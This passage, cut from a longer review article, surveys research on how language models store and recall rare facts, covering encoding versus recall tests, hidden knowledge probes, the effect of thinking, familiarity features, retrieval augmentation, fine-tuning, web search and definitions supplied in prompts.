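| Inference without encoding | It can't name Paterson from the passage, but passes the recall test with thinking, perhaps by combining other facts about Glasgow bands. |

### What the leading models store and recall

The table gives the share of facts in each of the four main profiles. Inference without encoding accounted for 1% or less of facts in all of these models.

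| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 17.6% | 17.9% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 19.6% | 10.3% | 65.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7% | 28.9% | 3.6% | 10.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

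Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Facts that were encoded but not recalled without thinking made up 26% of all the facts for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5. Thinking reduced those shares to 11% and 12%. Among models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall directly, but less than 20% of the facts that they hadn't encoded. This suggests that the passage test detects stored facts, though a fact that is easy to guess from a passage may also be easier to guess after thinking.

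Calderon and colleagues conclude that making models larger improves encoding more than recall. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% as size increased from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. But the smallest model had encoded so few facts that it had few it could fail to recall. Recall also improved greatly with size in this family. Of the facts each model had encoded, the smallest recalled about 6% without thinking and the largest about 47%.

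#### Popular and rare facts

The researchers then compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 percentage points. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. According to the paper's introduction, the recall gap is often more than 25 points in leading models. The recall gap was substantially larger than the encoding gap in all 13 models except the three smallest Gemma models.

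Multiplying its encoding and recall rates shows that Gemini 3 Pro both encoded and directly recalled about 60% of the rare facts and 84% of the popular ones. If it had recalled encoded rare facts as well as encoded popular ones, the figure for rare facts would have been about 80%. By this measure, poorer recall of rare facts accounts for about 20 of the 24 points between the groups.

Thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones, which reduced the gap between them to 12.5 points.

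In *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (2026), a summary for Google Research, Calderon and Yona infer that future gains in accuracy may come more from better use of what models already store than from larger models or more data.

### How far this applies to rare terms

WikiProfile's rare facts are not very rare. Every fact comes from the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article, and the researchers looked for facts that models had probably encoded so that they could also test small models. They dropped any fact if a model with Google Search could not find one clear answer to every question about it. A legal doctrine described on a single web page would be unlikely to pass these filters. The 94.5% encoding rate is therefore not an estimate for terms with fewer than 15 matches, the cut-off used by Jung and Gonen.

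Missing facts are still a large part of the problem for smaller models. The encoding gap between popular and rare facts was much wider in Gemma 3 4B than in the leading models. This fits the earlier document-count studies, which also used models weaker than today's best.

The passage may also help a model guess. Passages average 116 words, and the one in the Love and Money example gives the city, the year, the style of music and three bandmates. A model that had stored only a list of Glasgow bassists could do well with those clues. The researchers instructed their software to reject facts that were easy to guess, which should reduce the problem. Running the same test on facts newer than a model's training text could measure how much guessing remains, since the model could complete those correctly only by guessing.

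A less obvious problem is that a model needs to pass only one of two tests for encoding but all four for recall. Suppose that it has a 96% chance of passing any single test about a popular fact and an 89% chance for a rare one, and that the results are independent. The scoring rules alone would then produce most of the pattern in Gemini 3 Pro's results:

| | Popular facts | Rare facts |
|---|---|---|
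| Assumed chance of passing each test | 96% | 89% |
| Calculated chance of passing at least one of two | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Calculated chance of passing all four | 85% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, encoded facts recalled directly | 84.6% | 63.3% |

In this example, a difference of 7 points on each test becomes a gap of 1 point in encoding and 22 points in recall, although the passage doesn't help. This is an extreme case because it assumes that results for the same fact are independent. A model that answers one wording correctly will usually answer the other correctly too, and Calderon and colleagues found that performance did not differ significantly between their two styles of wording. The rules therefore explain less of the gap than the table suggests, but probably still explain some.

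Other results from the same study show that the recall problem is real. On the two direct questions alone, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, so it failed to answer direct questions about roughly one in six facts that it could produce from the passage. Comparing the question that follows the passage with the nearly identical direct question would best isolate the passage's effect.

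The direct questions are also the better guide for someone looking up a definition, because that person starts with the term and wants its meaning. Reverse questions were harder for almost every model, and GPT-5 recalled 74% of its encoded facts on them. In the larger models, 40% to 50% of the facts that failed the recall test failed only on reverse questions. But when the researchers gave the models four answers to choose from, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. This suggests that a model can recognize a rare word from its description even when it can't produce the word unaided.

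The study also does not measure how often models would decline to answer. It prompted them to give only a short answer and did not score responses that made no attempt.

### Correct answers that a model never gives

Researchers can also look for stored facts by measuring a model's internal activity. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) studied three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, chosen because the answers are hard to guess. Each model generated 1,000 answers to each question, and the researchers added the correct answer if it never appeared.

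They then ranked the answers in several ways. Some rankings used only the model's output, such as the probability of generating an answer or of responding "True" when asked whether it was correct. Another used a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. The researchers trained the probe on other facts, so it could not have learned the test answers during training.

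Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge as the share of answer pairs, one correct and one incorrect, in which the correct answer ranks higher. On this measure, the probe beat the best output-based method for every model and type of question. The average relative difference was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. The researchers call this difference hidden knowledge.

In one example, Gemma was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and none of its 1,000 answers was "Volvo Buses". But the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above all four wrong answers. This looks like a case of knowledge overshadowing, although the model's internal activity contained enough information to distinguish the two meanings. The example is weak evidence by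 itself, since a random ranking of these six answers would put the two correct ones at the top one time in 15.

In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The probe still ranked the correct answer first in some of these cases, amounting to 9% of all questions. The model had apparently stored those facts in full but almost never produced them. Chance may account for some of these rankings, particularly when there were few wrong answers to rank. In the remaining cases, 47% of all questions, the probe did not rank the correct answer first. The fact may have been missing, or the model may have encoded it in a way that a simple probe can't detect. For small models and difficult facts, these results give much less support than WikiProfile does to the idea that most errors are failures of recall.

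Hidden knowledge is also hard to use. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 generated answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the choices, but guaranteeing that would require already knowing the answer.

### Why thinking helps with simple facts

It isn't obvious why thinking should help a model name a bassist, since the question doesn't need to be broken into steps. Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to think gave the correct answer more consistently when they did so. For those models, this largely rules out the explanation that thinking only makes the answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right by chance. In most of the Gemma models, which had no such training, a prompt to reason step by step made correct answers less consistent.

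Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, examined why thinking helps models answer factual questions, using models that can run with thinking on or off. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set built from database facts. With thinking on, the models were more likely to answer correctly in one attempt, and the advantage often grew when they had up to 100 attempts. Thinking did not help more on questions labeled as needing several steps than on simple ones.

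Part of the benefit of thinking comes from the extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the improvement didn't come just from turning thinking mode on. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

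The paper also gives average accuracies of 27.9% and 56.9% with normal thinking. If those figures are comparable, meaningless filler accounted for at least three-quarters of the gain when the model had one attempt. The content of the thinking mattered more when the model had many attempts, and filler never matched normal thinking there.

The content of the thinking helps by bringing up related facts. With thinking turned off, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "Jitari Malla" when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then turned thinking off and put the facts from that list in the prompt, except the one that revealed the answer, and the model again answered correctly. When they replaced the facts with filler of about the same length, it named the seventh king.

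A model defining a rare legal term could benefit in the same way from first recalling the field, a related statute or a contrasting term, but it can also invent these intermediate facts. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when every checked fact in the model's thinking was true, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Difficult questions explain some of this gap, because they lead to both false intermediate facts and wrong answers. When Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question, attempts with false intermediate facts were still correct less often, but the difference was smaller.

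Thinking therefore helps less reliably when a model has stored little about a whole subject, because the related facts it recalls are also likely to be wrong. The model has even less relevant information to draw on when a term doesn't exist, and two thinking models in *PhantomBench* often made up meanings for such terms.

Developers may be able to improve this kind of thinking. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained to reason don't, by default, recall facts as well as they could, and that rewarding correct answers to factual questions can improve their recall. In a simulation, Gekhman and colleagues raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 31.3% by keeping only the attempts whose thinking contained facts that were all true. However, checking those facts required a web search, and a system that can search could look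 up the answer instead.

### Internal signals for familiar names

A model that fails to recall a fact could still decline to answer. Whether it declines seems to depend partly on internal signals that respond to how familiar a name is.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such signals in Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, with only a few active at a time. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

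Across all four entity types, some features were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. A feature for unknown entities responded to the film title "20 Angry Men" and the song title "Turquoise Submarine", while one for known entities responded to the real titles, "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". A name made of familiar words could therefore still activate a feature for unknown entities.

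To test whether these features affect answers, the researchers used steering, which means artificially strengthening a feature while the model runs. They asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown entities:

- Strengthening the feature for unknown entities made it decline almost every question. It could also make the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player.
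- Strengthening the feature for known entities made it decline slightly less often. In one example, the model originally declined to answer a question about an invented player, Wilson Brown, but made up an answer after steering.
- Altering the weights so that the model could no longer produce the feature for unknown entities made it decline much less often.

These experiments show that the features can cause a model to answer or decline, which a correlation alone could not show. But the steering added a signal about twice as large as the model's normal activity at that point, so the experiments don't show how much the features matter in ordinary use. The effects were also weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

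The same features influence recall. Parts of the model called attention heads carry facts from a name to the place where the model writes its answer. These heads draw more on known names than on unknown ones, but strengthening the feature for unknown entities made them draw less even on known names. If a rare name wrongly activates that feature, a stored fact could become harder to recall. The experiments don't establish how often this happens, partly because an entity whose facts the model had stored but couldn't recall would also have counted as unknown.

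#### How a half-familiar name could lead to an invented answer

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit, or group of connected features, that by default makes Claude respond that it can't answer. Features that activate for known names suppress this circuit and allow an answer. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude initially declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, an invented person, but hallucinated when the researchers injected signals of familiarity.

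The same thing could happen without steering if a model recognizes a name but hasn't stored the fact in question. A review of Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. His name may be familiar enough to suppress the model's default response even if the model lacks the fact the user wants. The model would then have to guess, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday.

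A model may also have stored false information about a familiar entity. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a small follow-up experiment, found that the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic. Steering worked on this false answer as it did on correct ones.

If terms work like names, a model may be most likely to wrongly define terms it has often seen without an explanation. These could be familiar enough to suppress its default response of declining to answer, even though its weights encode little about what they mean. A completely unfamiliar term might be safer because the model would be more likely to decline. Neither research group tested definitions, so this is only a prediction. One could test it by comparing how often a model wrongly defines these terms with how often it wrongly defines terms that are equally common but usually explained.

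Models also have internal signals that relate more directly to errors. In an earlier Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that tended to differ between questions the model was about to answer correctly and those it was about to get wrong. In ordinary text, the feature responded to phrases such as "remains under investigation". Given one question of each kind, the feature could be used to identify the one the model would get wrong about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model answered all of these questions, so a signal of likely error can be present without making the model decline.

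Asking a model directly may not reveal that signal either. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, Gemma 2 2B tended to favor "yes" even for entities it didn't know.

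## Trials of retrieval: giving the model documents to read

Retrieval augmentation can supply a rare fact that a model hasn't stored or can't recall. Most trials of this method use short questions about named people and things, so they are only indirect evidence about definitions.

### How retrieval works

Suppose a user asks "What is moonmilk?" and the system can search Wikipedia. The process has five steps:

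1. Before anyone asks a question, software splits the articles into passages and indexes them.
2. The system turns the user's question into a search query.
3. A search method scores the passages and ranks them.
4. The system copies the top passage, or the top few, into the prompt along with the question.
5. The model generates an answer from this longer prompt. Its weights don't change.

The standard keyword method, BM25, scores a passage by how often it contains the words of the query. It gives rare words more weight and adjusts for the passage's length. Few passages contain "moonmilk", so BM25 ranks the ones that do at the top. But it would miss a passage that used only the German name, "Mondmilch".

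Embedding search can find passages that are worded differently from the question. A neural network converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers, and the system ranks passages by how well their numbers match the question's. However, this network also learned from text, so it can have the same trouble with rare names as a language model. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about where John XIX, an eleventh-century pope, was born. The answer is Rome, but Contriever, a widely used embedding method, ranked first a passage about John X of Antioch, a modern church leader born in Syria.

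A system that gives a model retrieved documents can fail because the search doesn't find the answer or because the model doesn't use it. Researchers measure the search with recall@k, the share of questions for which at least one of the top k passages contains the answer. They test the model separately by giving it the right passage instead of search results.

### The first trials on rare facts

Kandpal and colleagues tested both parts with GPT-Neo models on Natural Questions. In one trial, they gave the models the 300 words of Wikipedia surrounding the correct answer. Accuracy rose greatly, especially for rare facts. The models now did better on rare facts than on common ones, as people had, which is further evidence that questions about rare facts aren't harder in themselves.

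In the other trial, BM25 chose three Wikipedia paragraphs for each question. Retrieval improved accuracy at every level of frequency, and rare facts again gained the most, although BM25 itself did slightly worse on them. These conditions were favorable because the answers to Natural Questions come from Wikipedia, whereas a user's rare term may not be in the collection being searched.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* showed that retrieval can also make a model's answers worse. The researchers gave davinci-003 the Wikipedia paragraph that Contriever ranked highest for each PopQA question. The table gives the share of questions with each result and, in brackets, how often the paragraph contained the right answer.

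| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Right without retrieval | 24% (83%) | 10% (14%) |
| Wrong without retrieval | 17% (88%) | 49% (11%) |

Retrieval changed wrong answers to right ones on 17% of the questions and right answers to wrong ones on 10%, a net gain of 7 percentage points. The two groups differed mostly in whether the search had found the answer, which it had for 88% of the first group but only 14% of the second.

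Failed searches also explain most of the remaining errors. With retrieval, davinci-003 still got 59% of the questions wrong, and the figures in the table imply that the retrieved paragraph lacked the right answer in nearly nine out of ten of those cases. In the rest, about 7% of all questions, the model answered wrongly even though the paragraph contained the answer.

This division is approximate because the researchers checked only whether the words of the answer appeared in the paragraph. One question was which country Pierre is in, meaning the city in South Dakota. Contriever found a page about an American basketball player named Pierre, and the model correctly answered "the United States" by coincidence.

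In the spoiled questions, a similar mistake often led to a wrong answer. Without retrieval, davinci-003 correctly called Michael Shelley a singer-songwriter. When given a page about another Michael Shelley, it called him a mathematician.

Retrieval helped most with obscure subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model using Contriever for retrieval outperformed davinci-003 without retrieval. For popular subjects, retrieval helped little or lowered accuracy, since davinci-003 could already answer many of the questions. A bad passage lowers accuracy less on rare subjects because the model would have answered fewer of those questions correctly without it. But the passage could still lead the model to give a false answer when it would otherwise have said "I don't know", and the study's accuracy scores don't measure how often this happened.

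### Deciding when to search

The same researchers therefore tested adaptive retrieval, in which the system searches only when the subject's Wikipedia page views are below a threshold. They used three-quarters of PopQA to set a separate threshold for each type of question, such as occupations or directors, and tested the thresholds on the rest. They repeated this with 100 random splits.

The best version reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points above the best method that treated every question alike. It retrieved passages with Contriever for questions about less popular subjects and had davinci-003 write a passage from memory before answering questions about more popular ones. Smaller models gained much less from the popularity threshold because they could answer so few questions from memory that retrieval was nearly always the better choice.

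Choosing when to search can't make up for poor search results. The table above implies that a system that always chose correctly between davinci-003's answers with and without Contriever would get 51% of the questions right, because both answers were wrong for the other 49%. The choice is simpler for rare terms, since a term with few page views or no Wikipedia article would normally fall below the threshold.

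Newer systems let the model decide whether to search. In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) first trained small models to answer questions both from memory and with search. Each model then answered the training questions several times from memory. If at least half of its answers to a question were right, the researchers labeled that question as not needing a search. Finally, they trained the model to reason about each question and predict its label.

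On PopQA, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with AdaSearch got 40.4% of questions right, compared with 44.8% for a version that searched almost every time and 23.1% for one that never searched. For a Qwen model of the same size, the figures were 42.8%, 43.9% and 17.3%. The AdaSearch models made 34% to 38% fewer searches than the versions that searched almost every time.

However, the models were poor at predicting when they could answer correctly without searching. When they chose not to search, Llama was right only 53% of the time and Qwen 45%, averaged over seven question sets. Searching would not have corrected all of the wrong answers, but a user asking about a rare term would probably prefer an unnecessary search to a guess. Lin and colleagues tested no models with more than 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may predict this better.

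This judgment may be least reliable for real but obscure subjects. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked models short questions about little-known artworks and research papers and about invented ones, using the same templates for both. The models tended to abstain on the invented items but gave more false answers about the real ones. The researchers suggest that a real item leaves some trace in the training text, which encourages a guess. If so, a model that searches only when it detects a gap in its knowledge could skip the search for a half-familiar term. The models in this test had no search tool, so the results don't show whether that happens.

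### Finding pages about obscure subjects

Studies disagree on whether obscure subjects are harder to search for. Kandpal and colleagues found that BM25 did slightly worse on them, but Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2024), in *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge*, found that several search methods did better on them. They think this is because fewer irrelevant passages mention an obscure subject. However, they searched only the Wikipedia pages of subjects in the test questions, which left out most of the pages that could have caused confusion.

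The search method makes a large difference. Zhang and colleagues divided PopQA into three frequency bands and measured how often the top ten passages contained the answer.

| Search method | Frequency 10 to 100 | 100 to 10,000 | Over 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | 62.6% | 46.2% | 53.8% |
| Contriever (embeddings) | 52.3% | 53.3% | 80.0% |
| NV-Embed (larger embedding model) | 55.0% | 63.5% | 89.9% |
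| RPDR (embeddings trained for rare subjects) | 74.5% | 76.8% | 81.3% |

NV-Embed was far better than BM25 for frequent subjects but worse for the rarest, where an exact match on an unusual name is more useful. Badhe and colleagues likewise warn that search systems can favor well-covered subjects.

RPDR is Contriever with extra training. Zhang and colleagues generated new questions from Wikidata, converted each one into an embedding, and had a second model try to reconstruct the question's text from the embedding. They kept the questions it could reconstruct, reasoning that Contriever could learn these more easily, and trained Contriever on about 22,000 of them. Training on the same number of questions without this selection raised the result in the rarest band from 52.3% to 66.8%. The selection therefore accounts for about 8 of the 22 points gained, and the extra training for the rest.

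Better search also led to better answers. In the rarest band, GPT-3.5 got 22.7% right without retrieval, 30.5% with BM25 and 41.4% with RPDR. But RPDR's training questions closely resembled PopQA's and used the same kind of templates, so the gain may be smaller for other questions. On EntityQuestions, RPDR found the answer for 54.6% of the rarest subjects and BM25 for 48.3%.

Zhang and colleagues examined 50 of RPDR's failures and found that 72% involved names with complex spelling, such as Ernő Noskó, a Hungarian footballer. BM25 handles such names better because it matches the letters and doesn't need to have learned the name. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to send each question to either BM25 or RPDR, which raised the result in the rarest band from 74.5% to 79.1%. A search system for technical vocabulary would probably also benefit from using both methods, since many drug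 names and Latin legal phrases have unusual spellings.

Another approach is to vary the wording of the search. *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026) adds paraphrases at several stages of retrieval and reports especially large gains for long-tail facts.

### Retrieval compared with fine-tuning

A developer with documents about rare terms could instead train the model on them. Soudani and colleagues compared the two approaches on 12 models with up to 11 billion parameters. For fine-tuning, they had another language model write questions and answers from summaries of Wikipedia articles. For retrieval, they supplied either the correct summary or the top passage found by DPR, an embedding method. The table shows accuracy on PopQA for three of the models.

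| Model | No help | Fine-tuned | DPR search | Correct summary supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM2, 1.6 billion parameters | 17.0% | 21.8% | 55.7% | 76.1% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 21.5% | 30.7% | 60.1% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 32.5% | 32.8% | 61.5% | 81.3% |

Retrieval was far better, especially for the least popular subjects. The imperfect search lowered accuracy by 20 points, the difference between the last two columns. Giving Llama 3 the top three passages instead of one recovered about 5 of those points. Even with the correct summary, the models missed about a fifth of the questions, partly because some answers were elsewhere in the article.

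Fine-tuning can make a model worse at using documents. The results in the table come from training a small set of added weights. When the researchers instead trained all of StableLM2's weights, its accuracy with the correct summary fell from 76% to 33%, and to 6% when a weaker program wrote the training questions. They attribute such losses to damage to the model's ability to reason from its prompt. Combining retrieval with training only the added weights raised StableLM2's accuracy with the correct summary to 82.1%, but slightly lowered Mistral's accuracy.

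This was a modest form of fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't show the limit of what training can achieve. Active Reading, in which a model writes its own study material, produced much larger gains on other questions. But it needed a lot of generated text, whereas a developer can add a new term to a retrieval system by indexing one document.

### Recent models with web search

Web search now solves most of the problem on short factual questions. GPT-4o got 38% of SimpleQA right from memory. Fan and colleagues cite scores of 90% for a version of GPT-4o with search and 95.1% for GPT-5 with thinking and search. About 3% of the test's reference answers may be wrong, so scores have little room to improve.

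Search also seems to make models more alike. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models answer one set of questions from memory and another with a search tool.

| Model | Accuracy, memory questions | Accuracy, search questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |
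| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% |

The 15 models scored from about 16% to 76% from memory, and from 60% to 84% with search. A small model with a search tool can evidently do well even if it has stored few obscure facts.

The two columns use different questions, so the difference between them does not measure how much search helped. Many of the search questions need several steps, and Cheng and colleagues removed those that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer from memory. A better comparison uses the questions they built around obscure Wikipedia subjects, which refer to the subject indirectly, much as one might ask for the birthplace of "Yoko Ono's spouse". Before that filtering, earlier Gemini models got 30% of these right without search and 38% with it. The small gain suggests that search is less useful when the system must first work out what to search for. Someone who remembers what a rare term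 means but not the term itself has a similar problem.

#### When the model has found the right source

Long answers are harder to get right than short ones because each claim needs support. *HalluHard* consists of 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming, each followed by further questions in the same conversation. In the first three subjects, models must cite a source for their factual claims, and the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims with a faulty reference or a source that doesn't support the claim. A true statement with the wrong source therefore counts as a hallucination. Programming answers are judged as a whole for invented software packages and functions.

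Web search reduced the average rate across the four subjects from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with thinking. For research questions, the results for the two kinds of fault are listed separately, and one claim can have both.

| Model | Faulty reference | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
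| GPT-5.2 with thinking and search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With search, the models usually cited a real and relevant source but often attributed details to it that it didn't contain. Some of these errors occurred because the models hadn't read the source, since they couldn't open PDFs from the search results and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopedia pages, which may explain why Claude did better.

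These models have newer versions now, so the percentages are probably out of date, but this type of error still matters for definitions. A system could cite the right statute but invent the maximum sum for a small claim, and the citation would make that sum look more trustworthy.

### Where search helps least

Jung and Gonen think web search often helps chatbots abstain on invented terms by finding no matches, though they give no figures. An exact keyword search for "entermolecule chemistry" can return nothing. But unless its developers set a minimum score, an embedding search ranks every passage it has and always returns the nearest ones, and a model could mistake a passage about ordinary molecular chemistry for evidence that the term exists.

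Real terms that appear on only a few pages are harder to handle. Jung and Gonen expect models to keep making errors about them even when a search finds some matches, because the models learned so little about these terms in training. Those pages may also all be false, as the ones about bixonimania were at first. A search that found them would still count as a success under recall@k if the answer key contained the same error.

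When retrieved pages conflict, the model has to choose which to rely on, and Badhe and colleagues list this as a remaining limitation of retrieval. The model may have learned enough about a common term to identify the page that is wrong, but with a rare term it may only be able to compare the pages with each other.

Ambiguous questions can cause retrieval to fail even when every page is accurate. Of the 50 RPDR failures that Zhang and colleagues examined, 24% involved ambiguous questions, such as one about the creator of "Finale", which could be an album or a song. None of these studies tests abbreviations, but abbreviations are likely to cause more failures, since the same three or four letters can stand for dozens of things. A search for the letters alone would tend to favor whichever meaning has the most pages. Adding the field to the query, such as "genetics" or "contract law", should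 help.

Most of this evidence is also in English. Jung and Gonen point out that searches in other languages may find too few pages about real terms, which would lead models to abstain on terms they should define. *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* leaves open whether its gains for rare facts extend beyond English. A keyword search could miss a relevant page if the language has many word endings or no standard spelling.

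Finally, some organizations can't allow web searches. Jung and Gonen cite privacy, safety and limited resources as reasons, and note that such restrictions are common in health care and national security, where errors can do the most harm. A web query can reveal a patient's condition or a confidential project. A hospital could instead search its own documents on its own computers. Soudani and colleagues had a similar company setting in mind when they restricted their collection. This would work for terms the documents explain, but someone would have to write the definition of any other term into the prompt.

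## Trials of in-context examples and definitions supplied in the prompt

Someone who has a correct definition of a rare term can put it in the prompt. People also add question-answer pairs on other subjects, or have the model write its own background text before it answers. These methods are easy to confuse because they all lengthen the prompt and leave the weights unchanged, but only a definition or sample uses of the term can add information about it that the weights lack.

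| Added text | Sample prompt |
|---|---|
| Question-answer pairs on other subjects | Question: What is a stalactite? Answer: A mineral formation that hangs from a cave roof. Question: What is entermolecule chemistry? Answer: I don't know. Question: What is moonmilk? Answer: |
| A definition of the term | "Moonmilk" means a soft, pale mineral deposit found in caves. Could a hard stalactite be moonmilk? |
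| Background text by the model | Write a short passage about moonmilk, then use it to answer this question: What is moonmilk? |

### Question-answer pairs on other subjects

In the first prompt, the stalactite pair shows how long an answer should be, and the pair about an invented term shows that "I don't know" is acceptable. Neither has information about moonmilk. Adding more such pairs may help the model produce a definition of moonmilk if it has stored one, but can't supply a missing definition. Kandpal and colleagues put four pairs in each prompt and found similar frequency trends with other numbers of pairs.

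*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) describes how example pairs of descriptions and words work when the model already knows the answer. The researchers gave a model descriptions and asked for the words they described. When the only example paired the same description with an arbitrary symbol, the model copied the symbol. As the researchers added correct pairs for other concepts, the model shifted to producing the right word. That word wasn't in the prompt, so it must have come from the weights.

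Lee, Atreya and colleagues (2023), in *Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge*, tested whether a model's performance depends on whether it already knows the answers to the example questions in the prompt. They used questions with several correct answers and built sets of five examples for which the model knew all or most of the answers, about half, or none. Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5 both did best with the half-known examples on all three question sets, but the gain over unknown examples was only 0.3 to 1.3 points on a 100-point scale that combines precision and recall.

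Lee and colleagues suggest that half-known examples encourage a model both to use its stored knowledge and to make educated guesses. Such guesses may raise a test score, but a wrong one is a hallucination, and every example in this study gave an answer rather than declining to. When the researchers showed only one correct answer per example, models were more accurate if they found that answer probable than if it was obscure. A prompt full of other rare terms may therefore be a poor way to ask about a rare term.

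#### Examples of abstention

Some prompts include an abstention among the sample answers, such as one in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) that lists "I don't know" next to "3 times" and "New York". A model might then abstain because it lacks the answer, or only because the prompt offers that response. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) separates these two causes by adding a third option to true-or-false questions. Some versions label it "I don't know", and others use a random word such as "Triangular", which doesn't express uncertainty. The paper concludes that both causes can apply.

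Telling a model not to hallucinate can also make it decline more questions without making it more selective about which ones. Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, asked a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B 1,000 questions based on Wikipedia. Adding "Do not generate hallucinations" to the prompt reduced wrong answers from 28.7% to 19.1% of all questions, but it reduced correct answers by the same 9.6 points, from 25.1% to 15.5%. Putting 20 paragraphs about hallucination in the prompt had a slightly smaller effect on both.

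Larger models may respond better to cautions, as GPT-5 did in the medical trial. However, *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that a carefully written system prompt can increase abstention without making it reliable.

### Definitions and sample uses of the term

*WinoDict* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of whether models can learn a word from its definition. One prompt defines the invented verb "plest" as being scared of something or wanting to avoid it. In the sentence that follows, councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they plested violence", and the model has to work out who "they" are. Google's PaLM 540B got 78.6% right on the 180 such items from the older of two question sets, compared with 95.6% when the sentences used the real words. With the invented words but no definitions, it scored 52%, about the same as guessing.

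PaLM's score rose to 88.4% when the definition was a synonym. Of the definitions grouped by length, it scored lowest on the longest quarter. It also did worse, at 75.6%, when the researchers assigned the new meaning to an existing word.

Leading models now apply a definition given in the prompt much more reliably. Wu and Xiao tested models on 1,244 human-written questions whose prompts redefine a familiar word or symbol. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning 99.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed it only 63.0% of the time.

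If a definition is available, it is safer to supply than an example sentence, which often fits several meanings. In one example from *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025), a made-up word replaces "revitalizes" in a sentence about food and a patient. Llama 3 8B defined the new word as "a type of food", while a version fine-tuned to learn words from context came closer with "to make something more intense or strong".

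#### Definitions from the original source

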